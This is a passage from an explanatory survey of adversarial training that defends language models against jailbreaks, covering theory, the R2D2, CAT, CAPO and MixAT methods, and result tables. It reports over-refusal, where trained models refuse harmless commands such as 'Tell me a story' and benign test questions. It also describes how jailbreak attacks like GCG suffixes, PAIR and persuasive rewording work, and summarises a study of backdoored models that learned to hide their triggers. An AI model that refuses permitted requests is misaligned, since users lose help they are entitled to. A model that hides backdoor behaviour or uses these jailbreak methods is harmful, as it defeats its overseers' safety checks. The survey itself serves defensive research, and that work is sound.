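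The pattern also did not hold for every other kind of jailbreak. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token ones. The training also lowered the models' scores on ordinary requests.

### Perturbed embeddings and attacks on the input

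In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why training a model against shifted embeddings should protect it from attacks written as text.

They add an embedding matrix $W^E$ to the linear transformer, which converts each input $x_i$ to $W^E x_i$. During training, the attacker shifts every embedded example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead changes $M$ of the original inputs, before they are embedded, by up to $\rho$ each. Their Theorem 2 bounds the resulting risk:

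$$R_{\rho,M} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $R_{\rho,M}$ is half the squared error under the worst allowed input attack, averaged over prompts.
- $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt.
- $\epsilon$ is the radius of the embedding attack used in training.
- $d$ is now the number of coordinates in an embedding, which must not exceed the number in an input.
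- $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs along different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest.
- $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the radius.

The condition on $d$ suits language models. A token can be written as a vector with one coordinate per vocabulary entry, perhaps 32,000, while its embedding may have 4,096.

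The simplest numerical case has one coordinate for both inputs and embeddings, inputs with variance 1, and a singular value of 1. Let the prompt have 100 examples and let the attacker move one of them by up to 10, so that $M\rho^2/N^2 = 0.01$. With the hidden constant set to 1, the first term of the bound falls quickly as the radius grows:

| Training radius $\epsilon$ | First term of the bound | Average answer to an unattacked prompt when 10 is correct |
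|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The last column follows from Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, which in this case multiplies the correct answer by about $1/(1.02+\epsilon^2)$.

The singular values matter too. With two embedding coordinates, a radius of 1 and singular values of 1 and 1, the first term is 1.01. With singular values of 2 and 0.5 it is about 15.3, because the large value raises the numerator and the small one lowers the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore propose ER-CAT (Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training), which adds a penalty for unequal singular values to the usual training loss:

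$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma}\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the mean singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls large values down and small values up. The bound motivates this penalty, but other choices could also lower the bound's first term. Shrinking all the singular values towards zero would do so, but the embeddings would then carry almost no information about the input. ER-CAT had mixed results on six language models.

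### Lost helpfulness and the limits of the proofs

Robust risk is never lower than ordinary error, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged. A low enough bound on robust risk would therefore also guarantee accuracy, but these bounds are too loose for that. Attacks don't affect a model that always outputs zero, and its risk is half the variance of the correct answer, or 0.5 in the one-coordinate example. As the training radius grows with the embedding matrix held fixed, the trained model approaches this constant output, so the $O(1)$ term must be large enough to cover its error.

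The earlier suffix theorem has the same problem, because its bound before simplification is at least four times the risk of a model that always answers zero. So neither theorem guarantees that the trained model does at least as well as one that ignores its prompt.

Answering zero to everything resembles refusing every request, and neither theoretical model includes a utility loss to prevent it. The theorems therefore cannot predict how much helpfulness an LLM will lose, but they show that a bound on robust risk can improve while ordinary answers get much worse.

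Some of the shrinkage comes from the method of proof. The worst attack is hard to calculate exactly, so both papers minimise a simpler surrogate loss that is never smaller than the real one. In the one-coordinate case, with a very long prompt and the embedding fixed, the original min-max problem can be solved directly. The best model is the ordinary one, which gives the full correct answer, up to a radius of about 1.25, and one that always answers zero beyond that. The model that minimises the surrogate loss already gives only half the correct answer at a radius of 1.

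The claim that a larger radius lowers the bound also assumes a fixed embedding matrix. Training can change this matrix, and in the one-coordinate case, scaling up the embedding keeps lowering the surrogate loss because a shift of fixed size then has less effect. Brief fine-tuning may leave a real model's embeddings close to their original scale, but the theorem does not prove this.

Both proofs also assume that training starts with several blocks of the attention matrices set to zero, and those blocks stay at zero throughout. Fine-tuning an LLM starts from pretrained weights that don't have this structure. An attacker in the regression setting also succeeds by causing any large error, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of harmful answer.

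Replacing ordinary softmax attention with linear attention is another doubtful simplification. Fu and Wang defend it by citing experiments in which the two had similar properties. Anwar and colleagues tested whether the similarity holds under attack, using transformers built like GPT-2, an early language model with softmax attention and several layers. Attacks designed for the linear model increased these transformers' error but did not make them give the attacker's chosen answer, whatever their depth. Ordinary transformers may therefore have weaknesses and defences that a proof about the linear model does not cover.

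In the same experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers against attacks on three examples, and the models often became much more robust to attacks on seven. This fits the idea that training on small attacks can protect against larger ones, though it does not test the square-root rule. Accuracy fell very little after training against altered inputs and moderately after training against altered labels. Transformers with softmax attention can apparently become robust without shrinking all their answers, perhaps by giving less weight to suspicious examples. The experiments used regression with 20 coordinates, and Anwar and colleagues caution against reading much into results from such a simple task.

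### Robustness on new tasks

Other theoretical work assumes that the attacker perturbs the query but leaves the examples in the prompt clean. This is more like altering an image than adding a jailbreak suffix. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, studied whether a one-layer linear transformer adversarially trained on many classification tasks would be robust on a new task.

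Their inputs combine strong and weak features, much like the distribution Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Ordinary training weights features roughly by their size, while adversarial training weights them by the square of their size and so relies more on the strong ones. Ignoring constant factors, if strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable at around 20 weak features per strong one, while the adversarially trained model stays robust up to around 400. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93%.

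Adversarial training fails completely when the perturbation is too large. Above a certain radius, the best one-layer model has all its weights at zero and gives the same output for every input. This failure is due to a limit of the model rather than the task. Kumano and colleagues point out that a rule based on the largest coordinate would classify every example correctly for perturbations up to half the size of the strong feature, but a single layer of linear attention cannot represent a suitable rule.

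*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) shows that deeper models can do better on tasks with two classes of normally distributed data. With enough layers, an adversarially trained linear transformer's error on attacked queries approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve as the numbers of training tasks and examples per prompt grow. Except in especially simple cases, ordinary training never reaches this level, even with unlimited data. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than the regression bounds because it compares the model with the best possible one, and a model that ignores its input would not meet it.

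Kumano proves that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited tasks and examples, so more data would not always remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In experiments with six-layer softmax transformers on pairs of image classes absent from training, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The new tasks in the theorem have the same underlying means and variances as the training tasks. Kumano says the practical value of the approach at the scale of modern pretraining is still unknown.

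## Training experiments with written attacks

The theorems cover only simplified models, so evidence about real language models has to come from training them and then attacking them. In the first such experiments, the attacks were text that people wrote or that a search over tokens found. Researchers compared a model trained on these attacks with one that was not. If the two models differ in no other way, the training caused any difference in robustness.

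### Human attackers and an injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a story-writing system that never describes a character being injured. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A classifier with 304 million weights, the only part of the system that was adversarially trained, then scores the proposed sentence for injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and requests another.

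The team began with 166,210 labelled passages, mostly harmless, and added attacks in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training passages to fool the classifier, and labellers judged that 46% of them contained an injury.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased such passages, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

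After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary passage for each new one they added, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of examples. Any gain therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount.

Contractors working without the tool needed 20 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but the tool offset most of that increase. Without the tool, a contractor could still find about 11 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with 24 before adversarial training.

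The remaining failures were milder on average, and more of them implied an injury without describing it. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The contractors' results therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do.

Adversarial training caused no visible drop in ordinary performance. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a new random sample, too few to reveal a modest improvement or decline. The threshold was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless passages, yet human raters judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones, because the generator can always write another sentence when one is rejected. A chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be far less useful, so this result may not apply to chat models.

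Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks that contractors had found against the others. Later classifiers caught more of the old attacks, but contractors still found new ones that worked. Testing only on old attacks would therefore have made the final classifier look safer than it was. The attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier classifiers already had most of its weaknesses.

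### Attack prompts from a fixed dataset

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, wanted to protect chat models against GCG, the automated search for suffixes. Running that search throughout training took too much computation, so they used harmful prompts from an existing dataset, which people had written to probe a model for failures.

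Training on harmful prompts alone soon produced a model that refused everything, so the team mixed them into ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on this mixture, drawing a harmful prompt 20% of the time and training the model to refuse it. They also continued training Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that already followed instructions. AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

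| Starting model | Share of harmful prompts | Success rate without attack | Success rate with GCG | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0% | 95% | 96% | 48.51% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 94% | 96% | 44.97% |
| Alpaca | 20% | 89% | 95% | 47.39% |

The training brought almost no robustness, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training because the models had barely learned to refuse. They still complied with 89% to 94% of harmful requests when nobody attacked them, so an adversarial suffix had few refusals to overcome. Jain and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to never having trained on prompts made by the optimiser.

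They also tried adding a step that made the dataset's harmful answers less probable, an early form of the away loss. With 20% harmful prompts, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With 10% and 5%, it repeated a single token in response to almost every prompt. A likely cause is that the loss for this step has no lower limit. Xhonneux and colleagues later saw the away loss dominate training in their preliminary experiments, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests.

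Simple preprocessing did much better in the same study. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before Vicuna-7B saw it, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. Paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10%. GCG suffixes depend on exact tokens, so a defence can defeat them without making the model more robust to other attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues treat training on a fixed set of attacks as data augmentation rather than adversarial training, because the attacks do not adapt to the model. The model learns less from a fixed attack as it gets better at refusing it. Suppose that the model refuses an attacked prompt with probability $p$ and otherwise complies. The toward loss is $-\log p$, and raising the model's score (its logit) for refusing lowers this loss at a rate of $1-p$. This rate falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, which leaves the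 example with a fiftieth of its earlier influence. A new search can find a version of the attack that lowers $p$ again, exposing a remaining weakness. A fixed set of older attacks also cannot represent an attacker who searches for new ones against the finished model.

Training in rounds, as in the injury experiment, falls between these two designs. Mazeika and colleagues describe another group's 2023 method, which generated new attacks four times during training.

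### How R2D2 renews its attacks

R2D2, which Mazeika's group published in February 2024, renews some of its attacks before every update. They applied it to the base version of Mistral 7B, a model that had not yet learned to act as a chat assistant. The run had 500 updates and worked as follows:

1. Create a pool of 180 attacks, each pairing a prompt with the harmful reply that the attack should produce.
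2. Draw eight attacks from the pool at random.
3. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model, and return the improved versions to the pool.
4. Compute the toward and away losses on these eight attacks, and the utility loss on ordinary conversations.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.
6. Repeat from step 2. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

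An attack that is never reset is selected about 22 times during training and receives about 110 GCG steps in total, while the model keeps changing. The GCG attack in Jain's tests ran for 500 steps. When Mazeika's group ran GCG for longer on the finished model, the attack still did not reach a low loss, which is evidence against the kind of collapse seen when image models are trained on one-step attacks.

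### R2D2's results by type of attack

The group tested the model on 400 harmful text requests and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. The table shows attack success rates for both models and for Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developers had trained against several rounds of human attacks.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
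| GCG suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG suffix found on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP, which adds persuasive arguments | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Stochastic few-shot, where a model imitates promising prompts | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR, where a model keeps rewording the request | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
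| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

The R2D2 model did better than Zephyr against every attack, but the gain shrank as the attacks became less like GCG, and was less than six points against TAP. Llama 2 was far more vulnerable than the R2D2 model to GCG suffixes, but much less vulnerable to every other attack in the table. The two models differ in too many ways to say why, but the results show that strong resistance to GCG does not reliably predict resistance to other attacks.

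Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need several different kinds of attack. MixAT, a later method, pursues this by combining written attacks with shifts to token embeddings, which take less compute to produce. Other later methods do so by using reinforcement learning to train a second model as the attacker.

The comparison with Zephyr also overstates what the adversary contributed. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output, while R2D2 includes a large amount of refusal training. Part of the fall in attack success would probably have happened without any GCG search during training, since success on plain requests also fell, from 65.8% to 14.2%. The experiment had no baseline with plain refusal training on the same requests, so it shows that the whole R2D2 procedure makes a model much harder to attack with GCG, but not how much of this comes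 from renewing the attacks.

The R2D2 model complied with 14.2% of plain requests but only 5.5% of those with a GCG suffix. The difference was greatest for requests that came with a supporting passage of text. The model complied with 48% of these when there was no attack, 21% with a GCG suffix, and none with a suffix found on other models. It had apparently learned to refuse requests with a gibberish suffix. Attackers can leave the suffix out, so an attacker who can choose whether to add one would succeed at least 14.2% of the time.

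The measured loss of helpfulness depends on which model the R2D2 model is compared with. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mazeika's group measured 6.0 for the R2D2 model and 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, another chat model from the same base. They took this as a sign that the R2D2 model had kept its general performance. In a later test by Xhonneux and colleagues, the R2D2 model scored 5.74, about a fifth lower than the 7.28 scored by Zephyr, the baseline for robustness.

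### What the model learned from the training prompts

Xhonneux's group also found that common ways of measuring helpfulness can miss refusals. Chat products wrap every message in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's, but common tests of knowledge leave it out. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% without the template, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while Zephyr refused none. On ARC, a set of science questions, the usual method only compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so it cannot detect refusals.

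The effect was much larger for short commands. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones in HarmBench, the collection of test requests that Mazeika's group had built. With the template on, Zephyr answered all 40 and R2D2 answered 17. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

The R2D2 model also complied with 12.5% of the harmful HarmBench requests that the team reworded politely. In the original tests by Mazeika's group, it had complied with 1% of short harmful requests that came without an attack. The two samples differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Zephyr complied with 52.5% of the polite requests, so the R2D2 model kept most of its advantage. The automated judge missed some harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher.

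A shortcut in the training data could explain both errors. Harmful requests in such datasets tend to be commands that begin with words like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model that refuses all short commands and answers everything else would therefore have low toward and away losses. Its utility loss would also be low if few of the ordinary training requests are phrased this way. The three-term loss would then not favour a model that understands which requests are harmful over one that has learned their style.

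A stronger GCG search would not fix this, because GCG changes only the suffix and not the command before it. The training data would need harmful requests in many styles, along with harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. The harmless requests matter most for reducing over-refusal, because with them in the data, training penalizes the model for refusing based on style alone.

This evidence covers one trained model and comes from small test sets written by researchers proposing a rival method. However, they checked the refusals to the 40 harmless requests by hand, and the gap between 17 and 40 answers is too large to be chance. Their own method had a similar problem on MMLU, where a version of Zephyr trained with it refused 217 questions when the template was used.

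### Backdoors that survive adversarial training

Learning the wrong cue is more serious when a model has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported training backdoors into language models and then trying to remove them with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

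This can happen when the search does not find the trigger. A model with an imprecise backdoor may also misbehave on prompts that resemble the trigger. The search finds some of these prompts, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Training can lower the loss either by removing the harmful behaviour or by limiting it to the exact trigger. If the training data never include that trigger, both solutions fit the data equally well. The measured attack success rate can then fall to zero while the trigger works as reliably as before.

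Generating new attacks does not solve this problem if none of them contains the trigger. Perturbing a model's hidden activations may help because it does not require guessing the trigger's wording. Xhonneux and colleagues mention work in which this sometimes made models stop responding to their triggers. Hubinger's group inserted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such hidden behaviours. It does show that a developer cannot conclude that a hidden behaviour is absent because a search failed to find it, even after training the model on everything the search did find.

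## Training experiments with perturbed token embeddings

Perturbing token embeddings takes far less computation than R2D2's search for written attacks. However, training against these perturbations protects a chat model only if the resistance carries over to written attacks.

### How CAT works

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method CAT, for continuous adversarial training. Each harmful request in its training data comes with a harmful answer that the attack should produce and a stock refusal that the model should give instead. For each harmful request, training goes as follows:

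1. Turn the request into its token embeddings.
2. Compute how the log-probability of the harmful answer changes with each embedding.
3. Move every embedding a small step in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, using the sign of the gradient as PGD does.
4. Keep each shifted embedding within a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its original position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
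6. Compute the toward and away losses on the shifted request and the utility loss on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.

CAT's perturbation radius is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, set at 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 and 7.5% for Zephyr. CAT trains on attacks that change only the embeddings of tokens already in the request, whereas GCG leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix. The training data contain seven ordinary examples for each harmful one, and training updates only a LoRA adapter.

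### How CAPO works

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) uses the same attack but replaces the three-term loss with a preference loss, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. It starts from the quantity

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

where $y$ is the refusal, $\hat{y}$ the harmful answer, $f_\theta$ the model in training and $f_{\theta_0}$ the original model, which sees the request without the attack. If $h$ is zero, the attacked model favours the refusal exactly as much as the original did when nobody attacked it. The loss is

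$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

and it is lowest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so training aims to make the odds of refusal over the harmful answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original odds. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 and the factor is about 148. A smaller $\beta$ therefore demands a larger change.

The loss rises again when $h$ overshoots the target, so making refusal ever more likely does not keep lowering the loss. Xhonneux and colleagues say that this keeps the model close to its original behaviour and makes a utility dataset unnecessary. But the loss uses only harmful requests, so it protects answers to ordinary requests only indirectly.

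### The saving in computation

On one A100 processor, an update to Mistral 7B took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO. R2D2's batch was four times as large, which explains part of the difference. Over a full training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 165.6 million passes through the model for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure of a 299-fold reduction matches CAPO's total, and the reduction for CAT is about 708-fold.

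The practical saving is probably much smaller. The count assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates, which at 1,567.8 seconds each would take one A100 about 870 hours. The R2D2 run that Mazeika and colleagues reported took 128 processor-hours. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) needed about 13 processor-hours to train Zephyr with CAT. By those figures, CAT takes about a tenth of the processor time that R2D2 does.

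### Robustness to written attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates and MT-Bench scores for conversation. The results table in the paper labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the paper's text and settings describe it as CAT.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
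| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Gemma (2B) | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 |
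| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 |

Training against shifted embeddings also made GCG much less successful on every model. It protected less reliably against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. CAT made no difference to PAIR's success on Phi-3-Mini and little difference on Mistral. A rewritten request has different tokens and often a different length, so its embeddings can lie far outside the small balls around the original ones.

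With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. Even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

MMLU scores fell by at most 3.6 points out of 100, while MT-Bench scores fell by up to 1.8 out of 10. The Zephyr model trained with CAT scored slightly lower than the R2D2 model on MT-Bench but did far better on the short harmless commands. Phi-3-Mini answered 39 of the 40 commands before adversarial training, 26 after CAT and 36 after CAPO.

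### Training without the attack

R2D2 had no baseline with plain refusal training, but Xhonneux and colleagues ran a similar control for CAPO by training with the same loss and no attack. GCG's success rate then fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. Training with the attack lowered it by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-Mini. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that the robustness comes from training against an attack, not just from further training on the same data.

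The control covers two small models and one kind of test attack, and CAT has no equivalent control. CAPO's loss also stops rewarding refusals once they reach the target, so without an attack it may be a weak form of refusal training, and a stronger form might have closed some of the gap.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried training with a single attack step as large as the perturbation radius. On Gemma, this reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, at least as much as ten steps did, but lowered scores on knowledge tests slightly more. In image classifiers, one-step training has sometimes appeared to work as well as multi-step training before robustness collapsed. The experiment does not rule out the same problem here, because it tested only one model and used only GCG.

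### How radius and preference strength change the result

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO at different values of $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ to map the trade-off between robustness and capability. They measured each model's MMLU score and the loss that GCG reached, where a higher loss means the attack worked less well. The models ranged from one that was very robust but had no measurable knowledge to one that was slightly less robust and slightly more capable than the original.

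As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8 and the MMLU score rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to 38%, as the training loss would suggest. The paper contradicts itself about the effect of the radius $\epsilon$. Its main text links a larger radius with more robustness and less utility, while its appendix gives the opposite. The main text is more plausible because a larger radius makes the training attack stronger, but the experiment does not settle the question.

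Across a few of these models, the loss under an embedding attack correlated with the loss under GCG at 0.99. If this held generally, developers could use embedding attacks to estimate robustness to text attacks, which take much more compute to run. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on about four models, all versions of Gemma, and it does not cover attacks that reword the request.

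### Six models with the same settings

Fu and Wang published a broader comparison in April 2026. They trained six chat models with CAT and with ER-CAT, which adds the penalty on unequal singular values that their theorem motivated. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, four of which add a suffix, and tried each attack prompt five times. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, as a win rate against an older OpenAI model, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Each cell below gives the figures for the original model, then CAT, then ER-CAT.

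| Model | GCG success rate (%) | Average success rate, six attacks (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 60.1 / 7.6 / 10.9 | 76.86 / 36.66 / 65.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 59.8 / 4.9 / 5.8 | 90.96 / 15.76 / 29.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 21.2 / 12.4 / 5.7 | 86.70 / 67.51 / 65.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 20.5 / 2.1 / 2.5 | 85.99 / 45.71 / 29.74 |
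| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 53.8 / 12.5 / 9.0 | 91.14 / 77.07 / 74.06 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.7 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 63.96 / 41.75 / 40.37 |

CAT made all six models harder to attack but less helpful. The drop in helpfulness varied widely, with Mistral's win rate falling by 75 points and Qwen's by 14. Fu and Wang used the same radius and loss weights for every model, and tuning these settings for each one might have avoided the largest drops.

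Mistral's results in two papers also illustrate the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model kept most of its conversational ability after CAT, but PAIR attacks succeeded 77.5% of the time. In Fu and Wang's tests, PAIR's success rate was only 12.2%, but the model lost most of its helpfulness. The model versions and test procedures differ, but the results look like two points on the same trade-off curve.

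Fu and Wang claim that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off than CAT. On Vicuna and Mistral, it raised the win rate by 28 and 13 points but also raised the average attack success rate by 3.3 and 0.9 points. On Llama 2 and Qwen, it lowered the average attack success rate by 6.7 and 3.5 points but also lowered the win rate by 1.8 and 3 points. Most developers would probably accept these trade-offs. On Llama 3, however, the win rate fell by another 16 points and the average attack success rate rose slightly, so ER-CAT was worse on both measures. It was also marginally worse on both for Gemma. The claim therefore holds for four models at most, and ER-CAT did not improve both measures on any of the six.

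The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the toward and away losses a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight alone could preserve helpfulness. When they varied the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0, the results on Vicuna and Qwen rose and fell without a clear trend. They suggest that their optimiser hid the effect by rescaling the gradients. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show whether the penalty contributes anything.

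### MixAT: perturbing rewritten requests

CAT's weakness against reworded requests suggests starting the embedding attack somewhere else. MixAT, the method proposed by Dékány and colleagues, first rewrites the harmful request with PAP, which adds persuasive arguments, and then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten text. Its perturbation set is

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

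where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones, so that the model still learns to refuse a request that nobody has disguised. The loss has the same three terms as in CAT.

Dékány and colleagues tested 40 requests with several attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. This is a better measure of security than the success rate of a single attack, because a real attacker can try several. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The CAT figures come from models they trained themselves.

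| Model | Training | Requests broken by any attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 100% | 98.8% | 6.14 |
| | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 5.37 |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 5.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 90% | 98.0% | 7.33 |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 6.57 |
| | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 100% | 99.2% | 8.53 |
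| | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% | 7.18 |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | 6.23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Original | 100% | 98.8% | 8.54 |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | 7.24 |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | 7.03 |

CAT looks much weaker by this measure than in tests with one attack at a time. MixAT does much better, but it made the three newer models too willing to refuse, and they left more than half of the harmless XSTest requests unanswered. All four models kept their knowledge, with MMLU scores falling by about two points or less.

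The Zephyr model trained on the rewritten requests without shifted embeddings still answered 94% of the XSTest requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the harmful requests. GCG alone succeeded 55% of the time. The embedding attack therefore produced much of the robustness and appears to have caused much of the over-refusal.

Using rewritten requests and shifted embeddings together also works better than using them in separate batches. In a variant called DualAT, each batch used either rewritten requests or shifted embeddings of plain requests, but never both. With DualAT on Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, and the model answered only 47.2% of the XSTest requests. MixAT did better on both measures, on Llama 3 as well as Zephyr.

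In another control, Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original model instead of renewing them as the model learned. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The paper gives MixAT's result on Zephyr as 12.5% in its text and 15.0% in its main table, a difference of one request.) Renewing the attacks therefore seems to account for a good part of the protection.

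GCG was MixAT's main remaining weakness, with a success rate of 22.5% on Llama 3. Making GCG attacks 10% of the training mixture lowered this rate to 2.5% and the share of prompts broken by at least one attack from 25% to 15%. However, training Zephyr on one H200 processor then took 16 hours instead of about 2, which loses most of the time saved by using embedding attacks.

LoRA also lets developers adjust the balance between robustness and utility after training. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the adapter's weights by a factor between 0 and 1.5. On Zephyr, larger factors lowered the attack success rate, but factors above 1 caused marked over-refusal. Between 0.5 and 1, the MixAT model kept good robustness and lost little utility. Its utility was similar to or higher than the CAT model's at every factor, and its attack success rate fell faster as the factor increased. Comparing methods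 across a range of settings is more informative than comparing one finished model of each kind.

### Distributional Adversarial Training: a wider range of requests

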